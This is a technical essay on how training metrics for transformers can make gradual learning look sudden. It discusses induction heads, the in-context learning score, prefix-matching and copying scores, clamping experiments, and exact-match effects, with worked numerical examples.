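Averaging hides much less if nearly every prediction depends on the same skill. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) created this situation in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* by training small transformers on Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. They drew new probabilities for every training sequence, so a model couldn't memorise them and had to estimate them from earlier tokens in the sequence.

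Three strategies are possible, each better than the last. A model can give every token the same probability. It can count how often each token has appeared in the sequence so far, which is a unigram strategy. Or it can count how often each token has followed the current one, a bigram strategy. If the sequence has k kinds of token, the best bigram estimate that token j comes next after token i is

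(times j has followed i + 1) / (times anything has followed i + k)

For example, a sequence might contain only A and B, with A as the current token. If six of the eight tokens that followed earlier As were B, the estimated probability that B comes next is (6 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.7. An induction circuit can compute this by attending to all the tokens that followed earlier As and averaging over them, instead of copying a single token.

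Edelman and colleagues measured how far the model's loss was above the loss it would have if it knew the true probabilities. They also measured how far its predictions were from those of each strategy. The predictions started out uniform. The loss then dropped quickly to the level of the unigram strategy and stayed near it for a long time, improving only slightly. It then dropped quickly again, almost to the lowest level possible, as the predictions moved from the unigram strategy to the bigram one. By the end, the two layers had the attention patterns of an induction circuit. In a one-layer transformer, the second drop never happened.

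The loss here is continuous and averages over all positions, yet it drops rapidly twice, with a plateau in between. When each token depended on the two before it, the loss also fell in stages, with one more stage than before.

The plateau partly reflects the training data. When Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on chains in which single-token counts carry no information, the models learned the bigram strategy much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. They suggest that the unigram strategy, which is easy to find, delays learning of the better bigram strategy. In the toy model, the plateau comes only from the small starting values, but a model can also plateau at a partial solution that already works fairly well.

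Their mathematical analysis nevertheless found the same kind of dependence between parts. In a simplified network, the first training step moves the second layer towards the right solution but leaves the first layer favouring the current token. The previous token gets the largest weight in the first layer only at the second step, once the second layer has begun to align with that solution. The simplified network spent little or no time at the unigram stage, so it doesn't fully reproduce the transformer's plateau.

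The analysis also predicted that, as a side effect, the first layer would develop a bias towards tokens an odd number of places back, although only the token immediately before is useful. Edelman and colleagues found this alternating pattern in the transformer shortly before the second drop, so the weights were already changing in a recognisable way when the loss had barely moved.

### Copying with two kinds of attention

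Transformers normally use a function called softmax to turn raw attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Theorists often study a simpler version, linear attention, that uses the scores directly. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on a single task, in which the model must output the previous token at each position in a sequence of random tokens. The previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit, performs this same operation.

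For a given number of training sequences, their Bayesian theory assigns a probability to each possible attention pattern, based on how well the pattern fits the data and how readily the network's weights can produce it. Two numbers are enough to describe the patterns that matter, one for attention spread evenly over the whole sequence and one for attention to the previous token.

With softmax attention, an almost even pattern and a copying pattern are each better than any pattern close to them. As the amount of data grows, the copying pattern improves relative to the almost even one, and at about 300 training sequences it becomes the better of the two. The best pattern then switches from one to the other without passing through anything in between, and the loss drops discontinuously. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, and the melting of ice is another example.

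With linear attention, the network ignores the context when it has very little data. With more data, it shifts rapidly but continuously to attending evenly to the whole sequence. The loss then plateaus, and as the data increases further, attention shifts gradually from the even pattern to copying. Lavie and colleagues note that these stages resemble those in the Markov-chain experiments, where the model first ignores the context, then counts tokens and then uses their order.

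The predictions agreed closely with networks trained with Adam, a standard training method. Some linear attention runs did not reach the best solution, and the comparison leaves them out. All the softmax runs reached it. The theory also predicted that the amount of data needed for softmax copying grows roughly in proportion to L(ln L)², where L is the sequence length, and the measured boundary followed this prediction.

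Both kinds of network did the same task, and Lavie and colleagues plotted the same continuous metric for both, so the metric can't explain why only one curve jumps. The theory also comes closer to the strict standard for a phase transition than a steep training curve does, because it derives the jump in a limit where the sequences and the network's internal representations become infinitely large.

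However, the horizontal axis of these graphs is the number of training sequences, not training time. Each point is a separate network at the end of its own training. A softmax network with more than 300 sequences still has to move from even attention to copying through many small changes to its weights, and its loss can pass through intermediate values as it does. The theory gives the network's final state for each amount of data, but not how long training takes to reach it.

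The same distinction matters for warning signs. Lavie and colleagues conclude that a first-order transition gives no advance signal, which would make the onset of copying impossible to predict from observable quantities. This conclusion applies to training a series of networks on more and more data. Within a single run, the weights could still show signs of progress, like the alternating pattern in the Markov-chain transformer. The theory also covers only one attention head in one layer, trained on random tokens with the right answers supplied. Lavie and colleagues name a two-layer transformer as the natural next step, partly to see whether adding the induction head itself changes the kind of transition.

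## The in-context learning score

Olsson and colleagues defined a checkpoint's in-context learning score as the gap in loss between early and late positions in the context. This gap widens sharply during a short period of training in which the average loss shows only a small bump.

### Computing the score

Olsson and colleagues took 10,000 random passages from their dataset, each 512 tokens long, and ran every checkpoint of every model on the same passages. For each checkpoint, they averaged the loss at each position over all the passages, which gave 512 averages. The score uses two of them:

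in-context learning score = (average loss at the 50th token) − (average loss at the 500th token)

If a checkpoint's average loss is 4.0 nats at the 50th token and 3.7 nats at the 500th, its score is 0.3 nats. A higher score means the model predicts late tokens better relative to early ones.

Papers differ on the sign of the score. Olsson and colleagues reverse the subtraction in their formal definition, so their graphs show negative scores that drop when in-context learning improves. In their text, they describe the results as positive amounts.

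The 50th and 500th tokens were chosen "somewhat arbitrarily". The 500th is near the end of the passage. By the 50th, a model has usually seen enough to identify the language and the type of document, so the score mostly leaves out the benefit of knowing these.

The words at the 50th position may happen to be harder or easier to predict than the words at the 500th. Reusing the same passages keeps this difference roughly constant from one checkpoint to the next, so it shifts the whole curve up or down without adding much noise to its shape. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) reduce the problem further by averaging the loss over positions 40 to 60 and 490 to 510, because the loss at a single position can spike.

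### The jump

The score is below 0.15 nats before the phase change and about 0.4 nats afterwards, where it stays for the rest of training. Olsson and colleagues found this pattern in models with two to 40 layers, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. In standard one-layer models, the score never rises much. When the researchers retrained the small models on a dataset of only internet books, the phase change developed in the same way.

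A difference in nats converts to a ratio of probabilities through the exponential function:

e^0.15 ≈ 1.16  and  e^0.4 ≈ 1.49

Before the phase change, the geometric mean probability of the correct token was at most about 1.16 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th. Afterwards it was about 1.49 times as high. These ratios compare geometric means because the score averages logarithms, and the ratio for individual tokens can be very different.

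Olsson and colleagues report that over 75% of the final score forms during the phase change, which implies that the score is 0.1 nats or less at the start of that window. However, they set the window by how fast the score was changing, so the score was bound to rise inside it. The size of the rise, the flat stretch after it, and the changes in other metrics within the same window are still real findings.

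In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) saw a similar rise in a separate two-layer model with about 3 million parameters. They divided its training into stages using a measure of how many small changes to the weights leave the loss unaffected, so the stage boundaries did not depend on the score. The score improved as induction heads formed, during the stage from step 8,500 to step 17,000. Runs with other random seeds had similar stages.

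That stage lasted as long as all the training before it, as did the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the larger study. The rise would take up half the width of a graph with a linear axis ending at step 17,000.

### Whether the positions produce the jump

The 50th and 500th positions are arbitrary, so a different pair might give a smoother curve. Olsson and colleagues answered this objection with two checks.

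For the first check, they calculated how steeply the loss falls as the position increases, using the logarithm of the position:

slope = d(loss) / d(ln position)

This slope is roughly the change in loss for a given percentage increase in context. The score is the sum of the slope from the 50th to the 500th position, with the sign reversed. That tenfold increase in context is about 3.3 doublings, so a score of 0.4 nats means that each doubling lowers the loss by 0.12 nats on average. A score of 0.15 nats means 0.045 nats per doubling.

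They plotted the slope as a map, with training time on one axis and token position on the other. Before the phase change, the loss largely stops falling at around the 50th token, whereas afterward it keeps falling past that point. The change covers a broad range of positions, so the jump would appear with many other pairs of tokens, not just the 50th and 500th.

The map also shows that, even before the phase change, the loss falls over roughly the first 50 tokens, so models already benefit from short stretches of context. The score omits this benefit because its baseline is close to the point where the early models' loss stops falling. Suppose the first 50 tokens lowered the loss by 1 nat both before and after the phase change. A score that included this drop would rise by 27%, from 1.1 to 1.4 nats, while the standard score would quadruple, from 0.1 to 0.4. The transition would be equally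 wide in both cases, but the choice of baseline affects whether in-context learning seems to appear from almost nothing.

The second check compared large models of different sizes. Olsson and colleagues replaced the 500th token with the 8,192nd, the last that these models can process, and varied the earlier position. Whichever earlier position they used, the models got similar scores. The similarity is therefore not an artifact of choosing the 50th and 500th tokens. The check compares models with each other and doesn't follow one model through training, so it doesn't show how suddenly the score rises.

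### Which tokens count

Both checks vary the position but average over every kind of token, and the average alone can't show how the gain is distributed. A rise of 0.3 nats could come from every late token becoming 1.35 times as probable, or from one late token in ten becoming 20 times as probable while the rest stayed the same, since a tenth of ln 20 is also about 0.3.

The second possibility is plausible if the gain comes mainly from copying, because only some tokens repeat earlier text. More tokens can do so at the 500th position than at the 50th, because there is ten times as much earlier text to copy from. The jump would then reflect copying, and other uses of context could still improve gradually. Testing this requires calculating the score separately for different kinds of token, as *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) did for tokens that the model could not have copied.

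When the model learns each token also matters. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) released loss curves for a million tokens in their contexts. It examined five tokens from each of ten stretches of training and found that the loss on each fell mainly in one short step, and that these steps came at widely different times. The tokens were chosen for their clear signal, so they may not be typical.

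The in-context learning score is an average over 10,000 passages, so it rises steeply only if enough late tokens improve at about the same time. This would happen if they depended on a shared skill such as copying. If they improved at unrelated times, the score would rise gradually, even if each one improved suddenly.

### What subtraction removes

An improvement that lowers both losses by the same amount doesn't change the score, and most of what a model learns early in training comes close to this. By about step 900, the model that Hoogland and colleagues trained had learned roughly how often each token follows each other token. Between then and step 6,500, it learned common sequences of three and four tokens. These skills use only the last few tokens, which a model has at the 50th position as well as at the 500th, so they lower both losses by similar amounts. The score can therefore stay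 low while the model is improving quickly.

Subtraction can also change the shape of a curve. This table uses invented numbers, in nats, to show two extreme cases at evenly spaced checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Case A: 50th | Case A: 500th | Case A: score | Case B: 50th | Case B: 500th | Case B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 6.90 | 0.10 | 5.00 | 4.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 5.90 | 0.10 | 4.98 | 4.84 | 0.14 |
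| 3 | 5.20 | 5.10 | 0.10 | 4.96 | 4.78 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 4.70 | 4.45 | 0.25 | 3.96 | 3.74 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 4.35 | 3.95 | 0.40 | 3.94 | 3.68 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 0.40 | 3.92 | 3.62 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 3.75 | 3.35 | 0.40 | 3.90 | 3.56 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 3.55 | 3.15 | 0.40 | 3.88 | 3.50 | 0.38 |

In case A, both losses fall along smooth, convex curves, but the score jumps from 0.10 to 0.40 between checkpoints 3 and 5. Its 10–90% transition width is 1.6 intervals, compared with about 5 for each loss.

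The jump in case A reflects a real change, because for two intervals the model improves faster on late tokens than on early ones. But the extra improvement is only 0.30 nats, while the loss at the 500th token falls by 3.75 nats over the whole run. Subtracting the early-token loss removes the large fall before the change and the slow fall after it, leaving a clean step.

In case B, both losses drop by about 1 nat between checkpoints 3 and 4, as they might if the model suddenly learned a grammatical rule that helps equally at every position. The score rises by 0.04 in every interval, so its graph is a straight line that doesn't show this drop, the most abrupt event in the run.

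Real training runs fall between these extremes. Olsson and colleagues' models have a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so uniform predictions would give a loss of about 11.1 nats. A gain of 0.3 nats on late tokens is small compared with the fall from that level, but it is fast enough to cause the bump in the average loss, so their models are less extreme than case A.

The score also makes the transition look narrow because it stays nearly flat after the jump, when most of the later improvement cancels out. The loss at the 500th token keeps falling for the rest of training, so the transition would be much wider if measured by that loss alone.

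### A flat score in an improving model

Olsson and colleagues list the constant score among their unexplained findings. After the phase change, the score is about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, and it changes little between then and the end of training. Even so, they warn that the mechanisms behind in-context learning could still be changing. The loss at the 50th token continues to improve, and lowering the loss by another 0.4 nats from a better starting point is probably harder, because the model has already made the easy gains.

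The scale also affects whether the benefit of context appears to have stopped growing. Suppose the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens are 4.0 and 3.6 nats at one checkpoint, and 3.0 and 2.6 nats at a later one. The score is 0.4 at both checkpoints. The typical probability of the correct token rises from 1.8% to 2.7% between the two positions at the first checkpoint, and from 5.0% to 7.4% at the second. Measured in percentage points, the benefit of context has grown from 0.9 to 2.4. The score stays the same because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 1.49 at both checkpoints.

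It is unclear why the ratio stays so nearly constant. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the information a model gets from context may overlap little with what it learns in other ways, so ordinary learning would not use up the gains available from context.

Small and large models have similar scores partly because large models gain most of their lead within the first ten tokens. Large models predict tokens better at every position, but over the rest of the passage their loss falls by roughly the same amount as that of small models. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models get more information from the opening words, partly because they already know more about the world and have less to learn from the text.

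A model can also use context by getting more out of the first ten tokens, but this gain comes before the 50th position and so does not directly affect the score. If this ability grew gradually over a training run, the score could stay flat throughout. A constant score therefore means only that the gain between two particular positions has stopped growing, not that in-context learning has stopped improving.

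### When a worse model gets a higher score

The score also rises if the loss at the 50th token gets worse while the loss at the 500th stays the same. Olsson and colleagues saw something similar when they disabled attention heads in their small models one at a time. Disabling induction heads lowered the score, as expected, but disabling most of the other heads appeared to raise it.

Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge or from the context. For example, it might predict the name of a capital city because it knows the fact, or because the name appeared earlier in the passage. Suppose that disabling a head damages the model's general knowledge and raises the loss at the 50th token by 0.3 nats. At the 500th token, where the answer is more likely to have appeared already, copying makes up for some of the damage and the loss rises by only 0.1 nats.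 The score goes up by 0.2 nats even though the model has become worse at both positions.

A similar problem affects comparisons between models. Kapl and colleagues trained three language models on the same 100 billion tokens: a standard model with 36 layers, a grown model that started with four layers and reached 36 by copying its own layers during training, and a looped model that ran one block of eight layers twice on each text. The grown and looped models gained more from context after the 50th token than the standard model did, but they started from a higher loss on early tokens. The grown model caught up with the standard one only at around the 1,000th token. The looped model, which has fewer distinct weights, still had a higher loss than the standard model at the end of the passage.

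Plotting the two losses next to the score shows which of them changed during a training run. In the runs that Olsson and colleagues studied, the loss at the 50th token fell over training, so worse prediction early in the context doesn't explain the higher final score.

The cancellation also affects which parts of a model seem important for in-context learning. Kapl and colleagues disabled groups of heads in their trained models by replacing each head's output with its average. One group was function-vector heads, which represent the task and which Yin and Steinhardt link to few-shot performance. In the standard model, disabling these heads raised the loss on late tokens more than disabling induction heads did. But the increase was nearly the same at most positions after the first few, so it mostly cancelled in the score. The increase from disabling induction heads grew with position, so it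 lowered the score more. A curve of the score over training is therefore especially sensitive to induction heads and can fail to show the development of other heads that matter just as much for predicting the 500th token.

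## The prefix-matching score

The in-context learning score is based on a model's predictions, so it can show that context has begun to help but not which part of the model is responsible. The prefix-matching score measures the attention heads directly. It is the share of a head's attention that goes to the token an induction head should attend to, on text built so that this token is always unambiguous.

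### Computing the score

To compute the score, researchers generate s random tokens, repeat them in the same order and run the model on the whole sequence. At each token in the second copy, an induction head should attend to whatever followed the same token in the first copy, which is always s − 1 places back. If a(i, j) is the attention a head gives from position i to position j, then Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, define the score as

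score = (1/s) × sum of a(i, i − s + 1), for i from s + 1 to 2s

Suppose the random tokens are K, R, M and T, so the model reads K R M T K R M T. The attention values here are invented:

| Position | Current token | Token to attend to | Attention given to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | K | R, at position 2 | 0.90 |
| 6 | R | M, at position 3 | 0.80 |
| 7 | M | T, at position 4 | 0.70 |
| 8 | T | K, at position 5 | 0.60 |

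The score is the average of the last column, 0.75. The last target is in the second copy because the K that followed the first T starts that copy.

A head that spread its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones would score 0.16 on this sequence. With 50 random tokens, the usual number in Aoyama and colleagues' tests, it would score 0.014. Short sequences therefore give high scores by chance. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that, in models with contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens, a head needed at least 0.72, 0.35 and 0.16 respectively to beat chance at the 1% level. They concluded that these models had not formed induction heads, although some raw scores looked high.

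Olsson and colleagues built each sequence from four copies of the same 25 random tokens and averaged the results over ten sequences. They began each sequence with a start-of-sequence marker because, without it, some heads that match prefixes on real text scored anomalously low.

### Attending and copying

Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head requires copying as well as prefix matching. A head copies when it raises the logit of the token it attends to. To score copying, they use a random sequence and add up how much the head's output directly raises the logits of the tokens in it. The score is the attended token's share of this total, rescaled to run from −1, when the head raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, when it raises only the logit of the attended token.

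The two scores can be far apart, as they are for some of the heads that Olsson and colleagues examined in their 13-billion-parameter model:

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head attends to the right place more reliably than the literal copying head, but its output favours the attended token only weakly. When it translates, it attends to the matching word in the other language but does not always raise the logit of the correct translation. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output further. Their models with more than 16 layers also contain a few heads that score well on prefix matching but are not induction heads, because their copying scores are negative.

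A rising prefix-matching curve shows that a head has learned where to attend, but not that it copies the token it attends to. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, use only the prefix-matching score to identify induction heads, on the grounds that many less relevant heads also copy. They acknowledge that the score is a proxy and that confirming that a head is a true induction head requires examining its mechanism.

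The score can also miss heads that directly raise the logit of the correct token. Aoyama and colleagues found such heads in some models they trained on highly repetitive artificial sequences, even though no head in those models had a high prefix-matching score. They could not explain this, but suggest that these heads may use a different mechanism.

### The rise during training

Olsson and colleagues computed the prefix-matching score for every head at every snapshot. In models with more than one layer, some heads' scores rose abruptly during the phase change, in the same window as the in-context learning score. The researchers had set this window using only the in-context learning score, so the heads' scores didn't have to rise inside it. The shared timing is good evidence of a connection, but by itself it can't show that the heads caused the improvement in in-context learning.

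They also checked the score against the weights of their small attention-only models. From the weights of an induction head and the previous-token heads before it, they calculated how much each pairing of a current token with a stored "preceded by" token adds to the raw attention score. An induction head should strongly favour pairings of a token with itself. The sum of the contributions from these self-pairings, called the trace, correlated well with the prefix-matching score, so the behaviour on random tokens reflects the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described.

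### Why the curve looks sharp

The prefix-matching score can't go above 1, so once a head gives nearly all its attention to the right token, further strengthening of its weights hardly changes the score. The trace has no upper limit. Olsson and colleagues reduced weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights, at around 5 billion tokens when training their small models, and the trace curves bend noticeably at that point. A score already near 1 has little room to show such a change.

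Softmax also sharpens the curve. Suppose a head can attend to 100 tokens, and the raw attention score, or attention logit, of the right token is higher than those of the 99 others by an amount d. If the others are all equal, the right token receives

attention = e^d / (e^d + 99)

| Logit advantage d | Attention to the right token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
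| 10 | 0.996 |

The logit advantage grows by 2 in every row, but nearly three quarters of the gain in attention comes as the advantage rises from 2 to 6. If the advantage kept growing at the same rate until it reached 20, the 10–90% width of the attention curve would be 22% of that period, compared with 80% for the advantage itself.

Attention reaches 0.5 when d equals the logarithm of the number of competing tokens, which is 4.6 for 99 competitors and 1.9 for seven. A head that strengthens steadily will therefore appear to emerge later on a longer test sequence.

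However, softmax is part of the model, not a step added in scoring. A head passes on information in proportion to its attention, so one that gives 0.07 to the right token retrieves little from it. The S-curve therefore fairly describes what the head does at each checkpoint. It is weaker evidence of how fast the weights changed, because steady growth in the logits would produce the same shape. Plotting the attention logits at the same checkpoints would help distinguish changes in the head's behavior from changes in its weights.

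Using random tokens also keeps the early part of the curve close to chance. On ordinary text, a head can sometimes find the right token by attending to words that plausibly come next, as the crude copying heads in one-layer models do. Random tokens remove this cue, so the test is more specific, but it can't detect partial skills that depend on real words.

The prefix-matching score also covers only part of what an induction head does on real text. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes replacing an induction head's attention in a two-layer model with a simple rule that attends only to the first token and to exact matches of the kind the score tests for. The rule recovered about 65% of the loss difference that removing the head would cause. Allowing it to match on two consecutive tokens recovered another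 10%.

### Summarising many heads

A model can have more than a thousand attention heads, each with its own curve. Researchers can plot them all, but to compare runs they usually need a single number at each checkpoint, and different summaries give differently shaped curves.

For example, imagine a model with 100 heads that all start at 0.01. Between each checkpoint and the next, one more head jumps to 0.90:

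| Checkpoint | Best head | Mean of top 2% | Mean of all heads | Heads above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.019 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.028 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.037 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.046 | 4 |

The best head's score jumps once and then stays flat, while the mean of all heads rises in a straight line. Averaging hides the individual jumps, as it can with the loss. If we plotted only the best head, the process would seem to be over by the second checkpoint, even though three of the four heads had not yet formed.

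Counting the heads above a threshold can make a gradual change look abrupt. If the scores of ten heads rose slowly together from 0.45 to 0.55, the number above 0.5 would jump from zero to ten. Olsson and colleagues describe the scores of real heads as a continuum in which a clear subset is far above chance, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary.

The mean score across all heads is usually small because few heads specialise in prefix matching. In Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% scored 0.3 or more, with the highest at 0.98. If those heads averaged 0.6 and the rest 0.01, the mean would be about 0.03.

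A top-percentage summary fits this distribution better, and Crosbie and Shutova's results suggest that the top heads matter for behaviour. They gave Llama-3-8B ten labelled examples of letter sequences, some of which repeated a pair of letters, and asked it to label a new one. Disabling the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered its accuracy from 91.3% to 59.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers lowered it only to 85.9%. Induction heads should suit this task because it involves repeated patterns, so the result doesn't show how much other few-shot tasks depend on them.

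A top-percentage curve also depends on when researchers choose the heads. If they choose the top 2% at the end of training and trace them back, the curve shows how those heads developed. Choosing again at every checkpoint can mix different heads over the course of the curve, including some that were strong for a while and then weakened.

### Clamping parts of the circuit

None of these summaries can show whether the weights themselves change suddenly. To study this, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they fixed certain activations (the values a network computes as it runs) at what a perfect component of the circuit would produce, and watched the model learn the rest.

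The models were attention-only transformers with two layers. Each input had two images, each followed by a label, and then a query image of the same class as one of the two. The model had to give the matching image's label. Because the labels were random in every sequence, the model couldn't memorise them. It first learned to guess between the two labels in the input, which gave 50% accuracy and a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. After a plateau, the loss suddenly fell almost to zero.

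Singh and colleagues measured each head's "induction strength", the attention from the query image to the correct label minus the attention to the incorrect one. Unlike the prefix-matching score, it uses the training task instead of repeated random tokens and subtracts attention to the wrong answer. Induction strength rose as the loss fell. Several heads in the second layer became induction heads, and they could replace one another. The strongest achieved 98% accuracy alone, but disabling it lowered the full model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, so a curve for the best head can miss much of the model's capacity for induction.

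For the clamping experiments, they kept only the strongest second-layer head and plotted the loss:

| Parts supplied | Parts the model had to learn | Shape of the loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar to the full circuit |
| Whole first-layer step | Matching in the second layer, and copying | Sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
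| Copying | First-layer step, and matching in the second layer | Small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| First-layer step and copying | Matching in the second layer | Close to exponential |
| First-layer step and matching in the second layer | Copying | Smooth exponential |

Because an exponential curve has no plateau, copying develops smoothly once the head attends to the right place. Second-layer matching develops almost as smoothly once the other parts work. The sudden drop appears when the model has to learn at least two of the parts together. Singh and colleagues conclude that the full transition comes from three smoothly developing parts: the first-layer step, second-layer matching and copying. Their evidence for the first-layer step is less direct, because they supplied that step and observed how the curve changed, rather than watching the model learn it alone.

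A three-factor version of the two-part skill described earlier behaves the same way. Fixing one factor speeds up learning, but the sudden drop remains. Fixing two makes the curve exponential.

The experiment that supplied only copying is the most relevant to the prefix-matching score, because the model then only had to learn to attend to the right token, which is what the score measures. The loss still had a plateau and a quick drop, so learning to attend can be abrupt even on a continuous metric. Softmax alone doesn't seem to explain this, because second-layer matching also passes through softmax and gave a nearly exponential curve when learned by itself. But these sequences had only five tokens. Softmax could contribute more to the plateau in a language model, where an induction head has to suppress hundreds or thousands of competing tokens.

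Singh and colleagues also varied the number of image classes and labels in the data. Adding classes slowed the learning of second-layer matching but not copying, while adding labels slowed the learning of copying but not matching. Either change delayed the drop in the full model. They suggest, but did not test, that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder.

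### Reducing a curve to an emergence point

To predict when induction heads form, Aoyama and colleagues needed a single emergence point for each training run. They took the best head's prefix-matching score at each checkpoint and fitted three connected straight lines to the scores, for the flat start, the rise and the plateau. The emergence point is where the first line meets the second. The slope of the second line is a separate measure of how fast the score rises.

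Other researchers have used the point of steepest slope, or the first checkpoint where the score passes a threshold, to date emergence. Suppose the score stays at 0 until 40 million tokens, rises steadily to 0.8 at 60 million and then levels off. The three-line rule puts emergence at 40 million tokens, and a threshold of 0.5 puts it at 52.5 million. If the rise were S-shaped instead, the steepest point would be near 50 million. In a second run that rises over the same period but only to 0.4, the three-line rule still gives 40 million, but the score never reaches the threshold. This difference matters because Aoyama and colleagues found that larger batches led to lower final scores.

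Using the three-line rule on 35 models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, they found that emergence depended on the batch size B (the number of sequences per update) and the context size C (the number of tokens per sequence). Model size made no detectable difference. Their formula is

updates before emergence = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

When they fitted the formula to four fifths of the models and predicted the rest, R² ranged from 0.77 to 0.93.

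With a context of 1,024 tokens and a batch size of 16, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens, before induction heads emerge. With a batch size of 512, it gives about 780 updates, but each update uses 32 times as many tokens, so the total is 407 million. Larger batches therefore make induction heads emerge earlier when the horizontal axis shows updates and later when it shows tokens.

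Checkpoint spacing also limits the precision of the emergence point. For the models they trained themselves, Aoyama and colleagues saved checkpoints every 10 million tokens between 10 and 100 million, and every 100 million after that. Around 407 million tokens, the lines are therefore fitted to few points. Repeating six of the configurations with two more random seeds gave similar emergence points, so random variation between runs had little effect, but all the runs used the same checkpoint spacing and the same rule.

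An emergence point can't show how abrupt a curve is, because slow and fast rises both have a first bend. To test whether the start of a rise and its speed can vary separately, Aoyama and colleagues changed the share of training passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens. A larger share made the score rise faster and further, but had no statistically clear effect on when the rise began.

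## Accuracy and exact match

A head's attention can improve for a long time before the model gets more answers right. Accuracy and exact match measure only the answers, scoring each one 1 or 0 and averaging the scores over the test. Exact match is the stricter of the two. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) defines it as the share of outputs identical to the target, character for character, so "United States" scores 0 if the target is "USA".

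Scoring by accuracy or exact match can make steady improvement look sudden, depending on how long the answers are, how the model generates them and how much the questions differ in difficulty.

### Answers of several tokens

A model can generate text by sampling, which means drawing each token at random according to its probability. To match a target of L tokens, it has to draw the right token L times in a row:

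chance of a match = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

Each p is the probability of the right token given that all the earlier tokens in the answer are right. If they all equal p, the chance is p^L. For an answer of five tokens:

| p | Chance that all five are right | Wrong tokens, on average | Total loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 3.47 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 1.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
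| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The third column is calculated by assuming that an error doesn't affect the tokens after it. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token and adds 14 percentage points to exact match, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 removes one more wrong token and adds 42 points.

If each token is correct independently with probability p, the expected exact-match score for a k-token answer is p^k. Suppose p rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 100 training steps. Exact match then takes 80 steps to rise from 10% to 90% for a one-token answer, 35 for five tokens and 10 for 20 tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues built the measurement-artifact argument on this formula. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) applies it to chains of reasoning, with p as the chance of getting each reasoning step right.

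Probabilities seldom rise evenly all the way to 1, though, and the narrowing depends heavily on how they get there. This table gives the width of the exact-match curve relative to the width for a one-token answer:

| How p approaches 1 | 1 token | 5 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a constant rate | 1 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Along a logistic curve | 1 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Exponentially, slowing from the start | 1 | 1.31 | 1.38 |

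Longer answers always delay the rise, but they don't always shorten it. In the last row, they make the transition wider because they need p to be very close to 1, and p approaches 1 slowly. The curve still looks more abrupt in one respect, because a 20-token answer takes 21 times as long as a one-token answer to reach 10%, which leaves a flat stretch at the start.

The same is true of the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues use as an illustration, in which the loss falls as a power of model size N:

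exact match = e^(−L(c/N)^a)

Here c and a are positive constants. Multiplying L by k has the same effect as multiplying c by k^(1/a), so on a logarithmic axis a longer answer moves the whole curve to the right without changing its shape. If the graph starts at a size where accuracy on short answers is already fairly high, only the curves for long answers start flat.

In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) derive a similar shift for answers with k fields that must all be right. If the remaining error shrinks as scale to the power −α, the scale needed to pass a given threshold grows by a factor of k^(1/α). With α = 0.5, four fields need 16 times the scale that one field does. When Alpay and Alakkad tested a panel of existing language models, the exact score on a multi-field answer stayed near zero until a single model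 passed the threshold, while a graded score rose smoothly.

### Why averages mislead

Raising an average per-token probability to the power L generally gives the wrong exact-match score, and the error can go either way.

Uneven probabilities within an answer make the true score lower than the estimate. If four tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the fifth has 0.3, the average is about 0.85, and the estimate is 0.85 to the fifth power, or about 0.45. The actual chance of a match is about 0.29, because a single wrong token makes the whole answer wrong.

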